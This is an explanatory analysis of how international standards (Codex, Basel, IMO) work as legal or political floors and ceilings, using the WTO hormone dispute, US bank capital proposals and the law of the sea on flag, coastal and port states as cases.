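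The EU had also invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that governments need not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a serious danger. The judges declined to decide whether the principle was part of general international law. They said panels should remember that responsible governments tend to be cautious about irreversible harm, such as loss of life. But precaution could not replace a risk assessment except under Article 5.7, which the EU had chosen not to use.

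These freedoms are most useful to a country that disagrees with mainstream scientists about a danger they have studied, and less useful when hardly anyone has studied the danger.

### Sanctions, a second ruling and a settlement

A WTO arbitrator gave the EU 15 months to comply, until 13 May 1999. The EU commissioned 17 scientific studies, and the day before the deadline it announced that it could not lift the ban. Arbitrators then calculated the annual harm to trade at US$116.8 million for the United States and Can$11.3 million for Canada, and the WTO authorised the two countries to retaliate up to those amounts. Both countries imposed 100% duties on a range of European products that summer.

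In 2003 the EU replaced the ban with a new one based on three opinions from its scientific committee. It kept a permanent ban on meat from cattle treated with oestradiol-17β, for which it believed it had a proper risk assessment. For the other five hormones, it made the ban provisional under Article 5.7. The United States and Canada were not persuaded and kept their duties, so the EU brought a case against them. In March 2008 a panel decided that the new ban still broke the rules.

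The WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2008), known as *Continued Suspension*, reversed the panel that October. The panel had heard from scientists and decided which of them were right, but its job was to review the EU's risk assessment, not to do one of its own. A panel should take four steps:

1. Identify the scientific basis of the rule.
2. Check that it comes from a respected and qualified source and meets the standards of legitimate science, even if most scientists disagree with it.
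3. Decide whether the government's reasoning is objective and coherent, and whether the evidence supports its conclusions.
4. Decide whether the results of the assessment sufficiently justify the rule.

The EU believed that no dose of oestradiol-17β was certain to be safe, while the United States and Canada believed there was a safe threshold above the levels found in meat. One of the scientists, Dr Cogliano, told the panel that neither view had been demonstrated and that both relied on assumptions. Another, Dr Guttenplan, thought the EU had thoroughly identified potential harms, but that the evidence that they actually occurred was weak. On such testimony, a panel that looks for the best science may reject the EU's position, while one that asks whether the position is respectable might accept it. The WTO Appellate Body also found that the process had been unfair, because two of the scientists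 had institutional ties that compromised their independence.

The judges also made Article 5.7 easier to use. The panel had held that, where international standards exist, a government can call the evidence insufficient only if a "critical mass" of new findings upsets the foundations of existing knowledge. The Appellate Body considered this far too demanding. It ruled that new evidence from a respected source is enough if it casts doubt on whether scientists can still assess the risk objectively. The EU had cited a test, 100 times more sensitive than older ones, that found much less natural oestradiol in young children than scientists had assumed. If children produce less of the hormone, the extra amount in meat could matter more. A JECFA assessment was evidence, but not conclusive evidence, that scientists knew enough to assess the risk.

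Even so, the WTO Appellate Body made no finding on whether the EU's new ban was lawful, because the panel's analysis was too flawed and the facts too disputed. It also confirmed that the EU had to assess the specific risk from residues in treated meat. The 1998 ruling remained in effect, and the Appellate Body recommended that the parties start another proceeding.

The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef and negotiated with the United States and Canada. In 2009 the EU agreed to let in more duty-free beef from cattle raised without the hormones, and the United States agreed to reduce and eventually remove its retaliatory duties. Canada later made a similar deal. North American ranchers could then sell more beef in Europe if they followed European rules in raising it.

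### The record since 1998

The main later rulings on strict food, animal and plant health rules are below. Some did not involve Codex, and some had no complete international standard to compare with the national rule, but the requirements of Article 5 still applied.

| Dispute | Rule | Who won | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia–Salmon (1998) | Ban on uncooked Canadian salmon | Canada | No proper risk assessment, and Australia tolerated similar risks from other fish |
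| Japan–Agricultural Products (1999) | Separate pest-treatment tests for each variety of fruit | United States | Too little evidence that varieties differed, and Japan had not followed up its provisional rule |
| Japan–Apples (2003) | Strict orchard controls against fire blight, a plant disease | United States | Too little evidence that mature, healthy apples spread the disease |
| EC–Biotech (2006) | Delays in approving genetically modified crops, and bans by some EU countries | United States, Canada and Argentina, on most points | Undue delay, and no adequate risk assessments for the national bans |
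| Continued Suspension (2008) | The EU's revised hormone ban | Nobody | The panel applied the wrong tests, and the Appellate Body could not finish the analysis |
| Australia–Apples (2010) | Conditions on apples from New Zealand | New Zealand, on most points | The evidence did not adequately support Australia's risk assessment |
| India–Agricultural Products (2015) | Bans on poultry products from countries reporting bird flu | United States | No risk assessment, and departure from the animal health standard |
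| Russia–Pigs (2017) | Ban on pigs and pork from the EU over African swine fever | EU | No risk assessment, and departure from the animal health standard |
| Korea–Radionuclides (2019) | Bans and extra tests on Japanese food after the Fukushima accident | Korea, on the main points | The panel misapplied the tests for necessity and discrimination |

None of these governments convinced the judges that a risk assessment justified its rule. But most strict rules never reach a panel, and exporters presumably prefer to challenge those with weak evidence behind them. These cases are therefore better evidence of how strict rules fail than of how often they would fail if challenged.

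The Korean case went best for a strict government. Korea accepted no more than the Codex benchmark for radiation from food, 1 millisievert a year. It also wanted to keep radiation in food at the levels of the ordinary environment and "as low as reasonably achievable". Japan argued that Korea could get the same protection by testing fish for caesium and rejecting any fish with more than 100 becquerels per kilogram. According to the WTO's appeal report, the panel reasoned that Japan had only to show that its alternative would keep consumers below 1 millisievert. The panel ruled in 2018 that most of Korea's measures restricted trade more than necessary.

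The Appellate Body reversed this finding in April 2019 because the panel had focused on the number and neglected Korea's other two aims. It also overturned the finding of discrimination. The panel had considered only the contamination in the products and not conditions where they came from, according to SeafoodSource's *WTO Appellate Body upholds Korean restrictions on Japanese food imports*. Korea still lost on a procedural point because it had not published its rules in enough detail.

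The ruling suggests that a government is harder to challenge successfully if it describes its level of protection partly in words, because the challenger must then show that its alternative meets both the numerical target and the unquantified aims. Nobody tested the science behind Korea's measures. *Are Korea's Import Bans on Japanese Foods Based on Scientific Principles?* (2019) points out that Japan chose not to invoke the treaty's scientific requirements. In *Korea*, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained that the Appellate Body had failed to resolve the dispute because it never decided whether the measures were lawful. The legal scholar Hongbum So notes that the measures stayed in place.

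### A ceiling or a duty to give reasons?

After *EC–Hormones*, a country whose rule is stricter than Codex still has to do more than give reasons for it. Under Article 5.8 of the SPS Agreement, an exporting country can ask why a rule departs from the international standard, and the importing country has to explain. If this were the only duty, Codex would do little to restrain strict countries.

There are good arguments for asking governments to justify their food rules. The trade law scholar Denise Prévost, in *Disciplining Health Regulations through the World Trade Organization's Agreement* (2023), describes how governments sometimes use these rules for political or protectionist ends. Her example is China, which put up customs barriers to Lithuanian food after Lithuania allowed Taiwan to open a representative office in its capital. This is harder when a government must publish its rules,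 let others comment on drafts and produce evidence of a risk. Having to respond to a risk assessment may also make honest regulators think more carefully about their aims and how to achieve them.

But WTO judges require evidence that supports a rule, not just reasons for it, and some sincere reasons don't count. Prévost notes that a government can act on public fears about a food only after it has shown scientifically that there is a risk. Yet a government that responds to consumers' strong objections to cloning or genetic modification may not be trying to protect its farmers. Prévost thinks the treaty's heavy reliance on science as a neutral test is misguided, because scientists have to fill gaps in their knowledge with assumptions and may reach different valid conclusions from the same data. She would keep the scientific requirement but wants judges to apply it with restraint.

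Judicial restraint seems reasonable, but it also has a drawback. If judges accepted public fear as sufficient grounds for a stricter rule, a government that wanted to protect its farmers could easily find or encourage such fear. The scientific test will block some rules made in good faith along with the protectionist ones.

How much the test restrains a government also depends on its resources. The EU could afford both 17 studies and the sanctions, so the ceiling didn't stop it from keeping its ban, though it lost roughly US$117 million a year in exports to the United States. A poor country that wants the strictest rule in the world might have no foreign assessment to borrow, no money for its own, and exports too important to risk. It would probably adopt the Codex standard instead, and the stricter rule would never come before a judge.

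### After the Appellate Body

The WTO can no longer reliably resolve such disputes. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body since 2017, accusing it of exceeding its powers, and in December 2019 it fell below the three members it needs to hear an appeal. Panels still hear cases, but a government that loses can prevent the panel's report from becoming binding by appealing to the Appellate Body, which now has no members. Prévost and other trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". The EU, China, Japan, Canada and some other members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

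This weakens the legal ceiling. If the United States challenged the hormone ban for the first time today, the EU could lose before the panel and avoid a binding ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. The United States could not then get the WTO's permission to retaliate. Country D could keep its 9 in the same way, even without a risk assessment.

Strict countries have also lost protections. In 1998, 2008 and 2019, the Appellate Body corrected panels that had ruled against the stricter country, each time giving regulators more freedom. A government with good evidence may now lose before an overly intrusive panel and have no way to get the ruling corrected. Exporting countries may also retaliate without permission. WTO arbitrators used to limit sanctions to the value of the lost trade, but a large country acting alone can threaten whatever tariffs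 it likes. Country D's evidence may then matter less than how much it sells to the complaining country.

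## Banking: why countries may exceed the Basel standards

A country can set stricter bank capital rules than the Basel standards without the kind of risk assessment that the EU lacked in the hormone dispute, because the standards are minimums and trade law has a broad exception for rules that protect the financial system. The pressure against stricter rules is mostly political. When American regulators proposed in 2023 to go beyond Basel, critics accused them of gold-plating, a disparaging term for setting national rules above an international minimum. The regulators withdrew the proposal in March 2026.

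### The charter's minimum requirements

Under the Basel Committee's charter, its standards are "minimum requirements" that members "may decide to go beyond" without having to give reasons. The charter is stricter about falling short. Members should implement the standards in full for internationally active banks, and a country that can't avoid departing from the text should seek the greatest possible equivalence in its rules and their results.

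The Basel Committee agreed the last part of Basel III in December 2017 and originally wanted it in force by January 2022. US regulators helped set that deadline but missed it, and the United States had not enacted the standards by early December 2026. American banks that ignore the 2017 standards break no law, because only national rules bind them.

### A bank with risk-weighted assets of 1,000

Capital requirements are percentages of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count at a higher share of their face value. A mortgage of 100 with a risk weight of 30% counts as 30. The strictest requirements concern common equity tier 1 (CET1), which consists mainly of shareholders' money and retained profits.

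Suppose a large global bank has risk-weighted assets of 1,000. Under Basel III, it needs CET1 of at least 4.5%, or 45, plus a conservation buffer of 2.5%, or 25. The bank may use this buffer to absorb losses, but must then limit dividends and bonuses until it has rebuilt the buffer. A global systemically important bank (G-SIB), whose failure could damage the world's financial system, also needs a surcharge that depends on its size, complexity and links to other banks.

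The United States goes furthest beyond Basel in its surcharge. It requires each G-SIB to calculate the surcharge by both Basel's method (method 1) and an American one (method 2), and to apply the higher result. The average surcharge in 2026 is 2.7% under method 2, compared with 1.4% under method 1, according to *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* by the Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, proposed a change that would reduce the average to 2.3%.

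| CET1 required | Basel | US, 2026 | US, as proposed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, 4.5% | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Conservation buffer, 2.5% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Average surcharge | 14 | 27 | 23 |
| Total | 84 | 97 | 93 |

The American bank needs 13 more in capital than Basel requires, or about 15% more. The real gap may be larger, because the Fed replaces the conservation buffer with one based on an annual stress test. This buffer is never below 2.5% and is often higher.

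Method 1 measures a bank's share of worldwide totals, so if every large bank grows by a tenth, no bank's score changes. Method 2 uses fixed coefficients, so the same growth raises every score. Method 2 also counts short-term wholesale funding, such as overnight loans from other financial firms, which lenders can withdraw quickly in a crisis.

A higher percentage does not always mean more capital, because countries also weigh risk differently. Suppose a country adopts the 9.3% in the last column but uses lower risk weights, so that the same loans count as 900 instead of 1,000. The bank then needs 83.7 in capital, slightly less than under Basel, even though the country's percentage is higher.

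### How peer reviews treat stricter rules

The Committee checks for this kind of shortfall through its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme. Officials from other members compare a country's rules with the Basel text, estimate how much each gap affects the capital ratios of the country's banks, and give the rules one of four grades, from "compliant" to "non-compliant".

Rules stricter than Basel, which reviewers call super-equivalent, neither lower nor raise a country's grade. Reviewers usually list them in an annex for information, but do not let strictness in one area make up for weakness in another. The American surcharge therefore could not offset low risk weights, even if a bank ended up with more capital overall.

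The Basel standards are a floor, and a country cannot choose which minimums to meet, but enforcement is weak. In 2014 reviewers found the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade, partly because it exempted many derivatives contracts with ordinary companies from a capital charge. The EU kept the exemption. A bad grade embarrasses a government and may worry foreign supervisors, but the Basel Committee cannot fine anyone or authorise trade sanctions.

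### Why trade law does not turn Basel into a ceiling

The SPS and TBT Agreements cover goods, so neither applies to bank capital. Banking falls under the GATS, the WTO's treaty on trade in services. An ordinary capital requirement is unlikely to violate the GATS, since it sets the same percentage for domestic and foreign-owned banks and does not limit how many may operate.

If a capital rule did conflict with the GATS, the government could still rely on the treaty's Annex on Financial Services. Under paragraph 2(a), a WTO member "shall not be prevented from taking measures for prudential reasons". The annex's examples of such reasons include protecting depositors and ensuring the stability of the financial system. The annex does not mention Basel or require a risk assessment. A government also does not have to show that its measure is necessary, although it must do so under several of the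 general exceptions in the GATS.

Under the exception, a measure that conflicts with the GATS must not be "used as a means of avoiding the Member's commitments or obligations". A literal reading of this condition could cancel the exception, because a government needs an exception only when it has failed to meet an obligation. The more sensible reading is that the condition excludes pretexts. For example, if a country has promised to treat foreign banks equally but imposes a surcharge on them alone, without evidence that they are riskier, the exception should not cover the surcharge even if the country calls it prudential.

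The main WTO case is *Argentina–Financial Services*. Panama challenged eight Argentine measures against countries that Argentina considered uncooperative in sharing tax information. Argentina invoked the prudential exception for two of them, which restricted foreign reinsurers and access to its capital market. In 2015 the panel gave governments considerable freedom to decide what counts as a prudential reason, and it did not require the danger to be imminent. But it did require a rational relationship of cause and effect between the measure and the reason, and found that Argentina had not shown one.

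On appeal, Panama argued that the exception covered only certain kinds of domestic regulation. The Appellate Body disagreed in 2016, ruling that the exception could cover any measure affecting the supply of financial services. Argentina won on other grounds, because the Appellate Body overturned the panel's findings of discrimination. The panel's account of prudential reasons is therefore useful guidance, but the Appellate Body never confirmed it.

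The judges in the hormone case had looked for a "rational relationship" between the ban and a risk assessment. The panel in the Argentine case looked for one between the measure and its purpose, which is much easier for a bank supervisor to show. More capital lets a bank absorb larger losses before its depositors are in danger. A complaining government might argue that prudence requires no more than the Basel minimum, but the charter's permission to exceed it would be a good answer.

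Some later trade agreements protect strict supervisors more explicitly. An annex to CETA, the EU-Canada trade agreement, lets either side set stricter prudential rules than their common international commitments require. These provisions are of little use to regulators outside finance. A government could invoke the GATS exception for a rule on how banks use AI, but probably not for a rule on how developers must test frontier models.

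### How EU law limits what member states may add

The EU is the main example of a legal ceiling on bank capital. Its Capital Requirements Regulation applies the 4.5% minimum directly in every member state, and a national parliament can't replace it with 6%. Member states and their supervisors can require more capital only through the tools in EU law, such as extra requirements for a particular bank and buffers against specified risks.

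One of these tools is the systemic risk buffer, for dangers to the financial system that the other requirements do not adequately cover. The authority must explain why the buffer is proportionate and why other tools would not be enough. It must also review the buffer at least every two years, and the buffer must not do disproportionate harm to the financial systems of other member states. The procedure depends on the size of the buffer. If it applies to all the assets of the bank in the example:

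- up to 3%, or 30, the authority notifies EU bodies but does not need their approval;
- above 3% and up to 5%, or 50, it asks for the European Commission's opinion, and must follow a negative opinion or explain why it won't;
- above 5%, it needs the Commission's authorisation.

This is a conditional ceiling, but a less restrictive one than Codex. A small addition needs only modest justification, and a government learns within months whether the Commission objects. In food, a country may wait through years of litigation to learn whether its rule is lawful, and the legal test is the same however far the rule goes beyond the standard.

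When the Commission proposed the law in 2011, it sought to limit national additions because it feared that uncoordinated stricter rules would push risks into other member states or into firms outside banking regulation. A bank that must suddenly raise its capital ratio may cut lending abroad before it cuts lending at home, so strict rules in one country can harm another, as lax rules can. Britain, then a member of the EU, argued in 2012 for more freedom because its taxpayers would have to rescue its very large banks if they failed. Both concerns were reasonable, and the buffer was part of the compromise.

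Basel remains a floor in this arrangement, and the ceiling comes entirely from EU law. The EU's AI Act raises a similar question about maximum harmonisation. A group of countries that adopts a common AI standard could likewise set a ceiling for its own members, even if the standard was intended only as a floor.

### Gold-plating in the United States

The strongest evidence that a floor can become a ceiling comes from the United States, which has no such law. In July 2023 the Fed and two other federal agencies proposed rules to implement the 2017 Basel standards. They estimated that the rules would raise CET1 requirements by 16% for the affected bank holding companies, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

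Banks objected strongly to the 2023 proposal, as did some pension funds and investment firms, and some of the regulators dissented. Many critics complained that the agencies had gone beyond Basel. *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026), a memo by the law firm Debevoise, likewise describes the proposal as consistent with Basel in structure but gold-plated in ways that would have significantly raised capital requirements across the banking system. The clearest examples are mortgages, where the proposal added 20 percentage points to the Basel risk weights, and retail loans, where it added 10.

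A mortgage for 70% of a home's value has a risk weight of 30% under Basel and had one of 50% under the 2023 proposal. At the 9.7% requirement in the example, a bank lending 100 would need capital of 2.9 under Basel and 4.9 under the proposal. But 50% was already the usual American weight. The agencies had mostly declined to lower a weight above Basel's, although they also proposed a new charge for operational risks such as fraud and system failures.

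On 19 March 2026 the agencies rescinded the 2023 proposal and published a replacement. They also published the new surcharge proposal and a proposal for smaller banks. Some of the main changes are below.

| Rule | Basel | 2023 proposal | March 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk weight for the mortgage above | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Risk weight for an ordinary retail loan | 75% | 85% | 75% |
| Risk weight for a large, creditworthy company with no listed securities | 100% | 100% | 65% |
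| Minimum collateral margins for certain short-term loans against securities | Included | Included | Dropped |
| Standard calculation of trading risk | Supports a floor under banks' own models | Supports a floor | Caps the models' result in some cases |

In the first two rows, the regulators removed the extra amounts and stopped exactly at Basel, which fits the idea of a political ceiling very well. In the other rows, the 2023 proposal had only followed Basel, and the new one goes below it. Debevoise points out that no other major jurisdiction had adopted the rule on collateral margins. The competitive complaint is much the same as with gold-plating, even though American banks were only being asked to comply with an agreed international standard before their competitors. Banks care how their rules compare with those their rivals actually face, which may be weaker than the written standard.

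In the surcharge proposal, the Fed also uses the Basel minimum to decide how much too high its own stricter measure has risen. The proposal would divide the method 2 coefficients by 1.2, because total scores under method 2 have grown 20% more than those under method 1 since the end of 2019. In *Capital Rules for the Real Economy* (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, described this as "realigning our surcharge with the international method". The Financial Services Forum similarly calls the stricter American method a significant deviation from Basel, though the charter plainly allows it.

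It is hard to know how much the gold-plating charge alone affected the outcome. Critics also complained that the 2023 proposal lacked thorough economic analysis, overlapped with the stress tests, and placed heavy burdens on regional banks. A new administration that favoured deregulation took office in January 2025, and Bowman later took over the post from Michael Barr, who had led the work on the 2023 proposal. The administration might have cut the requirements even without that charge.

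The regulators kept some requirements that are stricter than Basel's. Even after the proposed cut, the average surcharge would be well above the 1.4% that Basel's method produces. The March proposal also leaves out some of Basel's lower risk weights, including 85% for loans to small and medium-sized companies and 80% for certain high-quality infrastructure and other project loans. Basel seems to have been most effective as a political ceiling where critics could compare a simple Basel number with the American one.

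### The regulators' reasons

The regulators say they want requirements to match risk, and that matching Basel is only part of this goal. Bowman argues that excessive capital requirements make credit scarcer and push lending to firms outside banking regulation. When the Fed adopted the surcharge in 2015, it promised to review the coefficients regularly, but it never completed a review. Surcharges kept rising even when the largest banks grew only about as fast as the economy. The new proposal would link the coefficients to economic growth to prevent such increases.

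This is a good argument against the old formula. A bank does not become more dangerous merely because prices and the whole economy have grown, and a strict country should be able to correct a mistake without anyone accusing it of weakness. The argument is less useful for deciding how large the surcharge should be, since a regulator could link the coefficients to growth from now on and leave the present surcharges unchanged.

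Bowman also defends the departures from Basel as adjustments for American conditions. For instance, the Basel formula for operational risk counts some fee income and expenses separately, while the proposal would offset them against each other, which helps banks with large credit card businesses. She points out that American stress tests already require capital for some of the risks that Basel covers, which is a fair reason not to add every Basel rule to the existing ones. She says the combined changes are modest and would leave requirements higher than under the 2019 rules.

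In a statement published by the Federal Reserve (2026), its chair, Jerome Powell, said the main proposal in the package would help the United States meet its commitment to Basel III while suiting the American banking system.

The agencies estimate that the proposal to implement Basel III would by itself raise the largest banks' CET1 requirements by 1.4%, according to Debevoise. Combined with the surcharge proposal, it would lower them by 2.4%, and planned changes to the stress tests would bring the total cut to 4.8%. A country can thus adopt an international standard, raise the requirements that the standard covers, and still end up requiring less capital overall by reducing its national additions at the same time.

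### The case for higher capital

Barr, who remained on the Fed's board, voted against all three proposals. Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, counted more than 20 material departures below Basel. He accepted that each might have a rationale, but thought that together they produced a much weaker framework. Including a recent change to another capital rule, he put the reduction in the G-SIBs' tier 1 requirements at 6%, or $60 billion. (Tier 1 is a slightly broader measure than CET1.)

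Barr particularly objected to measuring the American surcharge against the international one. The two methods are designed to measure danger differently, so a gap between them does not show that the stricter one is wrong. The Fed had expected short-term wholesale funding, for example, to make up 20% of method 2 scores, but it came to about 30%. The proposal would bring its share back to 20%. Barr concluded instead that banks rely on this fragile funding more than the Fed expected and that the danger is therefore greater. Between 2016 and 2024, such funding rose from about 30% to 40% of the banks' risk-weighted assets.

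Barr's argument is persuasive in that a regulator should at least find out whether risk has grown before it recalibrates a safety measure that gives a worse reading than expected. The argument is weaker as a defence of the whole surcharge, because some of the surcharge's growth came from ordinary economic expansion. Better Markets (2026), which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, goes further and wants G-SIB requirements to rise.

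Barr also feared a race to the bottom, in which other countries might reject the floor under banks' own models of trading risk if the United States did. There is some evidence that countries watch one another closely. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed its version of the 2017 standards by a year, to January 2027, partly to see what the Americans would do. But Barr also thought that foreign regulators would have more confidence in American banks if the United States adopted the full standards, which gives a country a practical reason to meet the standards but hardly any reason to exceed them.

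A common minimum should protect well-regulated banks from laxer competitors, but in the American debate it also helped critics argue that stricter rules were excessive, because it gave them an official number agreed by experts from many countries. That number is a poor guide to how much capital is enough, since reluctant countries can hold it down in negotiations. But a regulator that goes beyond it still has to persuade the public that the extra safety is worth the cost, and the American agencies did this badly in 2023. Their 2026 proposal came with hundreds of pages of economic analysis.

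There was still no final rule in early December 2026. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Fed to vote by the end of the year, as Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman*. The Fed's board has scheduled the vote for 10 December, according to Gayed (2026) in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*.

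## Shipping: a minimum for some states and a limit for others

IMO rules are minimum standards for the country that registers a ship, which may set stricter ones. A country whose waters the ship only crosses usually can't apply a stricter hull or crew rule to it, so for that country the IMO rule is a limit. A country whose port the ship enters has more freedom, which the EU has used to charge ships for their greenhouse gas emissions.

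### Flag, coastal and port states

The law of the sea gives powers over a ship to its flag state, which registers it; to coastal states, whose waters it sails through; and to port states, whose ports it enters. Most seafaring countries are all three. Britain is the flag state of a ferry on its register, a coastal state to a Liberian tanker passing through the English Channel, and the port state if that tanker unloads at Southampton.

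The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea divides power over ships among these states. It refers to "generally accepted" international rules, which in shipping come mainly from the IMO. The convention therefore gives IMO rules a legal effect beyond their wording, as the SPS Agreement does for Codex texts. The United States has never joined the convention but accepts most of its rules on navigation as customary law.

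### What the convention allows each state

Article 211(2) sets a floor by requiring a flag state's pollution rules for its own ships to "at least have the same effect" as the generally accepted international rules. Article 94 imposes a similar duty for safety matters such as construction and crew training.

A coastal state's territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles from its coast. Foreign ships may cross it without permission if they do not threaten the coastal state's peace, good order or security, a right known as innocent passage. Article 21(2) bars the coastal state from applying its own rules on design, construction, manning or equipment to these ships, unless the rules give effect to generally accepted international ones. This ceiling is stricter than the one on food safety rules, because a coastal state can't exceed it by producing a risk assessment.

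The ceiling covers only those four subjects. A coastal state may regulate traffic and pollution in its territorial sea, so it can prohibit a discharge that the IMO permits. It can also require tankers and nuclear-powered ships to keep to particular sea lanes. But Article 24 forbids it to impose requirements that in practice deny innocent passage or to discriminate between ships of different countries. Article 26 prohibits charging a foreign ship merely for passing through.

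Coastal states have less power in the exclusive economic zone, which can extend to 200 nautical miles from the coast. Under Article 211(5), their pollution rules for foreign ships must conform to the international ones, so the ceiling there covers discharges too. Article 211(6) allows an exception for a clearly defined area with special ecological or traffic conditions. The coastal state sends the IMO scientific and technical evidence, and the IMO has 12 months to decide whether the area qualifies. Special rules cannot apply to foreign ships until 15 months after the state submitted its case. The IMO must also agree to any additional rules the state writes itself, which may cover discharges and navigation but not hulls or crews.

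The international standard is a ceiling that a coastal state can exceed only if the IMO approves its rule in advance. A food regulator, by contrast, can adopt a strict rule first and has to defend it only if another government complains.

Article 234 gives coastal states much more freedom in icy waters. Canada, which had passed its own Arctic pollution law in 1970, pressed for the article. It applies within the exclusive economic zone where ice covers the sea for most of the year and makes navigation exceptionally hazardous, and where pollution could do major or irreversible ecological harm. A coastal state may set its own pollution rules there without the IMO's approval. The rules must be non-discriminatory, have due regard to navigation and be based on the best available scientific evidence. As the Arctic warms and more ships arrive, some waters may no longer have ice for most of the year,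 and the coastal state could then lose this power there.

Article 25(2) recognises that a state may set conditions for entering its ports, and lets it stop ships heading there from breaching them. Article 211(3) requires a state that sets special anti-pollution conditions for entry to publicise them and inform the IMO. Neither article requires the conditions to match international rules, although trade agreements or other treaties may limit them.

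A flag state that thinks a coastal state has interfered with navigation can usually bring a case under a binding procedure. If the two governments have not accepted the same court, the case goes to arbitration. This procedure does not depend on a standing appeals body like the WTO's, so the legal ceiling in shipping may be easier to enforce than the one in food.

### A stricter hull rule in five situations

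A double hull puts a gap between a tanker's outer shell and its oil tanks, so a minor collision is less likely to cause a spill. Suppose the generally accepted rule is a gap of 2 metres, and Country D wants 3 metres because its coast is unusually fragile.

| Country D's role | Ship | May D require 3 metres? | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag state | Tanker on D's register | Yes | 211(2) |
| Coastal state, territorial sea | Country A's tanker, passing through | No | 21(2) |
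| Coastal state, exclusive economic zone | Country A's tanker, passing through | No, even in a special area | 211(5) and (6) |
| Coastal state, ice-covered waters | Country A's tanker, passing through | Probably, with scientific support | 234 |
| Port state | Country A's tanker, unloading in D | Yes, if D publicises the rule and informs the IMO | 25(2) and 211(3) |

Country D may therefore have to let a tanker that it would not accept on its own register pass close to its beaches. A shipowner who dislikes the rule can also easily escape Country D's power as a flag state by registering the tanker in Country A instead.

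The port rule is harder to avoid if D imports a lot of oil. Owners who want that business have to build tankers with the wider gap. A tanker keeps the same hull wherever it goes, so D's rule also protects other coasts along the route. The United States used this power after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, when it required double hulls on tankers using its ports. A small island that tankers pass but seldom visit can't do the same.

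A crew-training rule stricter than the IMO's would have the same legal status in most of these situations, since training is part of how an owner mans a ship. But it would protect other coasts less, because an owner could put the better-trained crew on ships bound for D and leave the other crews as they were.

### Why negotiators split the powers

The convention's preamble mentions easier international communication and protection of the marine environment. Those aims conflict when a ship passes many coasts on one voyage. If every coastal state could set its own hull rule, the owner would have to meet the strictest one on the route, and a single state could in effect close a busy sea lane. Local rules on discharges are easier to follow, because a crew can hold its waste until the ship has left the area. This difference explains why Article 21(2) covers hulls, crews and equipment but not discharges.

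The division also reflects who pays for strict rules. A port state that demands too much loses trade or pays more for freight, so it has a reason to be moderate. A coastal state gains little from ships that only pass by, so it could impose expensive requirements on them at almost no cost to itself.

But the same coastal state bears the damage if that ship sinks. It has to rely on the flag state to enforce the international rules and on the IMO to make them strict enough. This arrangement is reasonable if the IMO keeps its standards up to date, but it serves coastal states poorly if a few governments can delay a stricter standard for years, as has happened with greenhouse gases.

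### The EU's charge on ships' emissions

The EU has put a price on emissions from shipping without waiting for the IMO to do so. Since January 2024, its emissions trading system (ETS) has applied to ships of at least 5,000 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) that call at EU ports under any flag, according to Chambers' *The Inclusion of Maritime Transport in the EU Emissions Trading System*. Shipping companies must hand over an allowance for each tonne of emissions the system covers.

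The EU charges for all emissions in port and on voyages within the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), according to *ETS Extension to maritime* from EMSA, the EU's maritime safety agency. On voyages to or from other countries, the charge covers half of the emissions. The Council of the EU explains that this leaves other countries to decide what to do about the other half while there is no equivalent global price. The EU phased the charge in, applying it to 40% of chargeable emissions for 2024, 70% for 2025 and 100% from 2026. The charge has also covered methane and nitrous oxide since 2026.

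The ferry industry puts the cost at about €250 per tonne of diesel, according to MarineLink's *Interferry Concerned Over EU Emission Reg Delays* (2026). At that rate, a ship that burns 1,000 tonnes on a voyage owes €250,000 if it sails between two EU ports, €125,000 if it sails between Singapore and Rotterdam, and nothing if it passes the EU without calling at a port.

A charge that depends on port calls gives owners a reason to change their routes. A container ship from Asia could stop at a port just outside the EU and move its containers to another ship, so that the charge applied only to the short last leg. EU law therefore disregards container ships' stops at listed transhipment ports nearby, so the charge is still based on the longer voyage.

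The legal objection is that ships burn much of the fuel on the high seas, outside EU waters. Article 218 of the law of the sea convention lets a port state prosecute a visiting ship for a discharge on the high seas, but only if the discharge broke international rules. A critic could therefore argue that a port state should not be able to enforce stricter rules of its own there. The EU's best answer is that it charges ships as a condition of doing business in its ports, and that Article 211(3) sets no maximum for entry conditions. This seems the better reading of the text, though it supports a rule about the ship's hull, which is in the port, more clearly than a rule about what the ship did before it arrived.

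### The IMO Net-Zero Framework in December 2026

The IMO's own climate measure is still unfinished. In April 2025 its members approved the draft Net-Zero Framework, which combined a standard for ships' fuel with a price on emissions. It set two levels of targets for reducing the greenhouse gases released per unit of fuel energy between 2028 and 2035. A ship that missed them would have to buy "remedial units", priced according to how far it fell short. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries make their shipping cleaner.

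After approving the framework, members still had to adopt it formally before it could enter into force. In October 2025 they voted to postpone that decision for a year, after opposition led by the United States and Saudi Arabia. The EU, China, Brazil and small island states supported the framework, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

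The IMO had reserved 4 December 2026 for the vote but used the day to extend its regular committee meeting. According to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026), some delegations had argued that measures with mandatory payments did not belong in the IMO's air pollution rules. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames a handful of countries for the second delay and notes that most members backed the core design.

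The members did agree on a three-page outline as the basis for a new legal text. It replaces the two levels of targets with a single level that would later split in two, but it doesn't give the new targets. It would also let companies that miss a target invest in cleaner shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief points out that some of these investments could earn a return, so a company might profit from missing its target.

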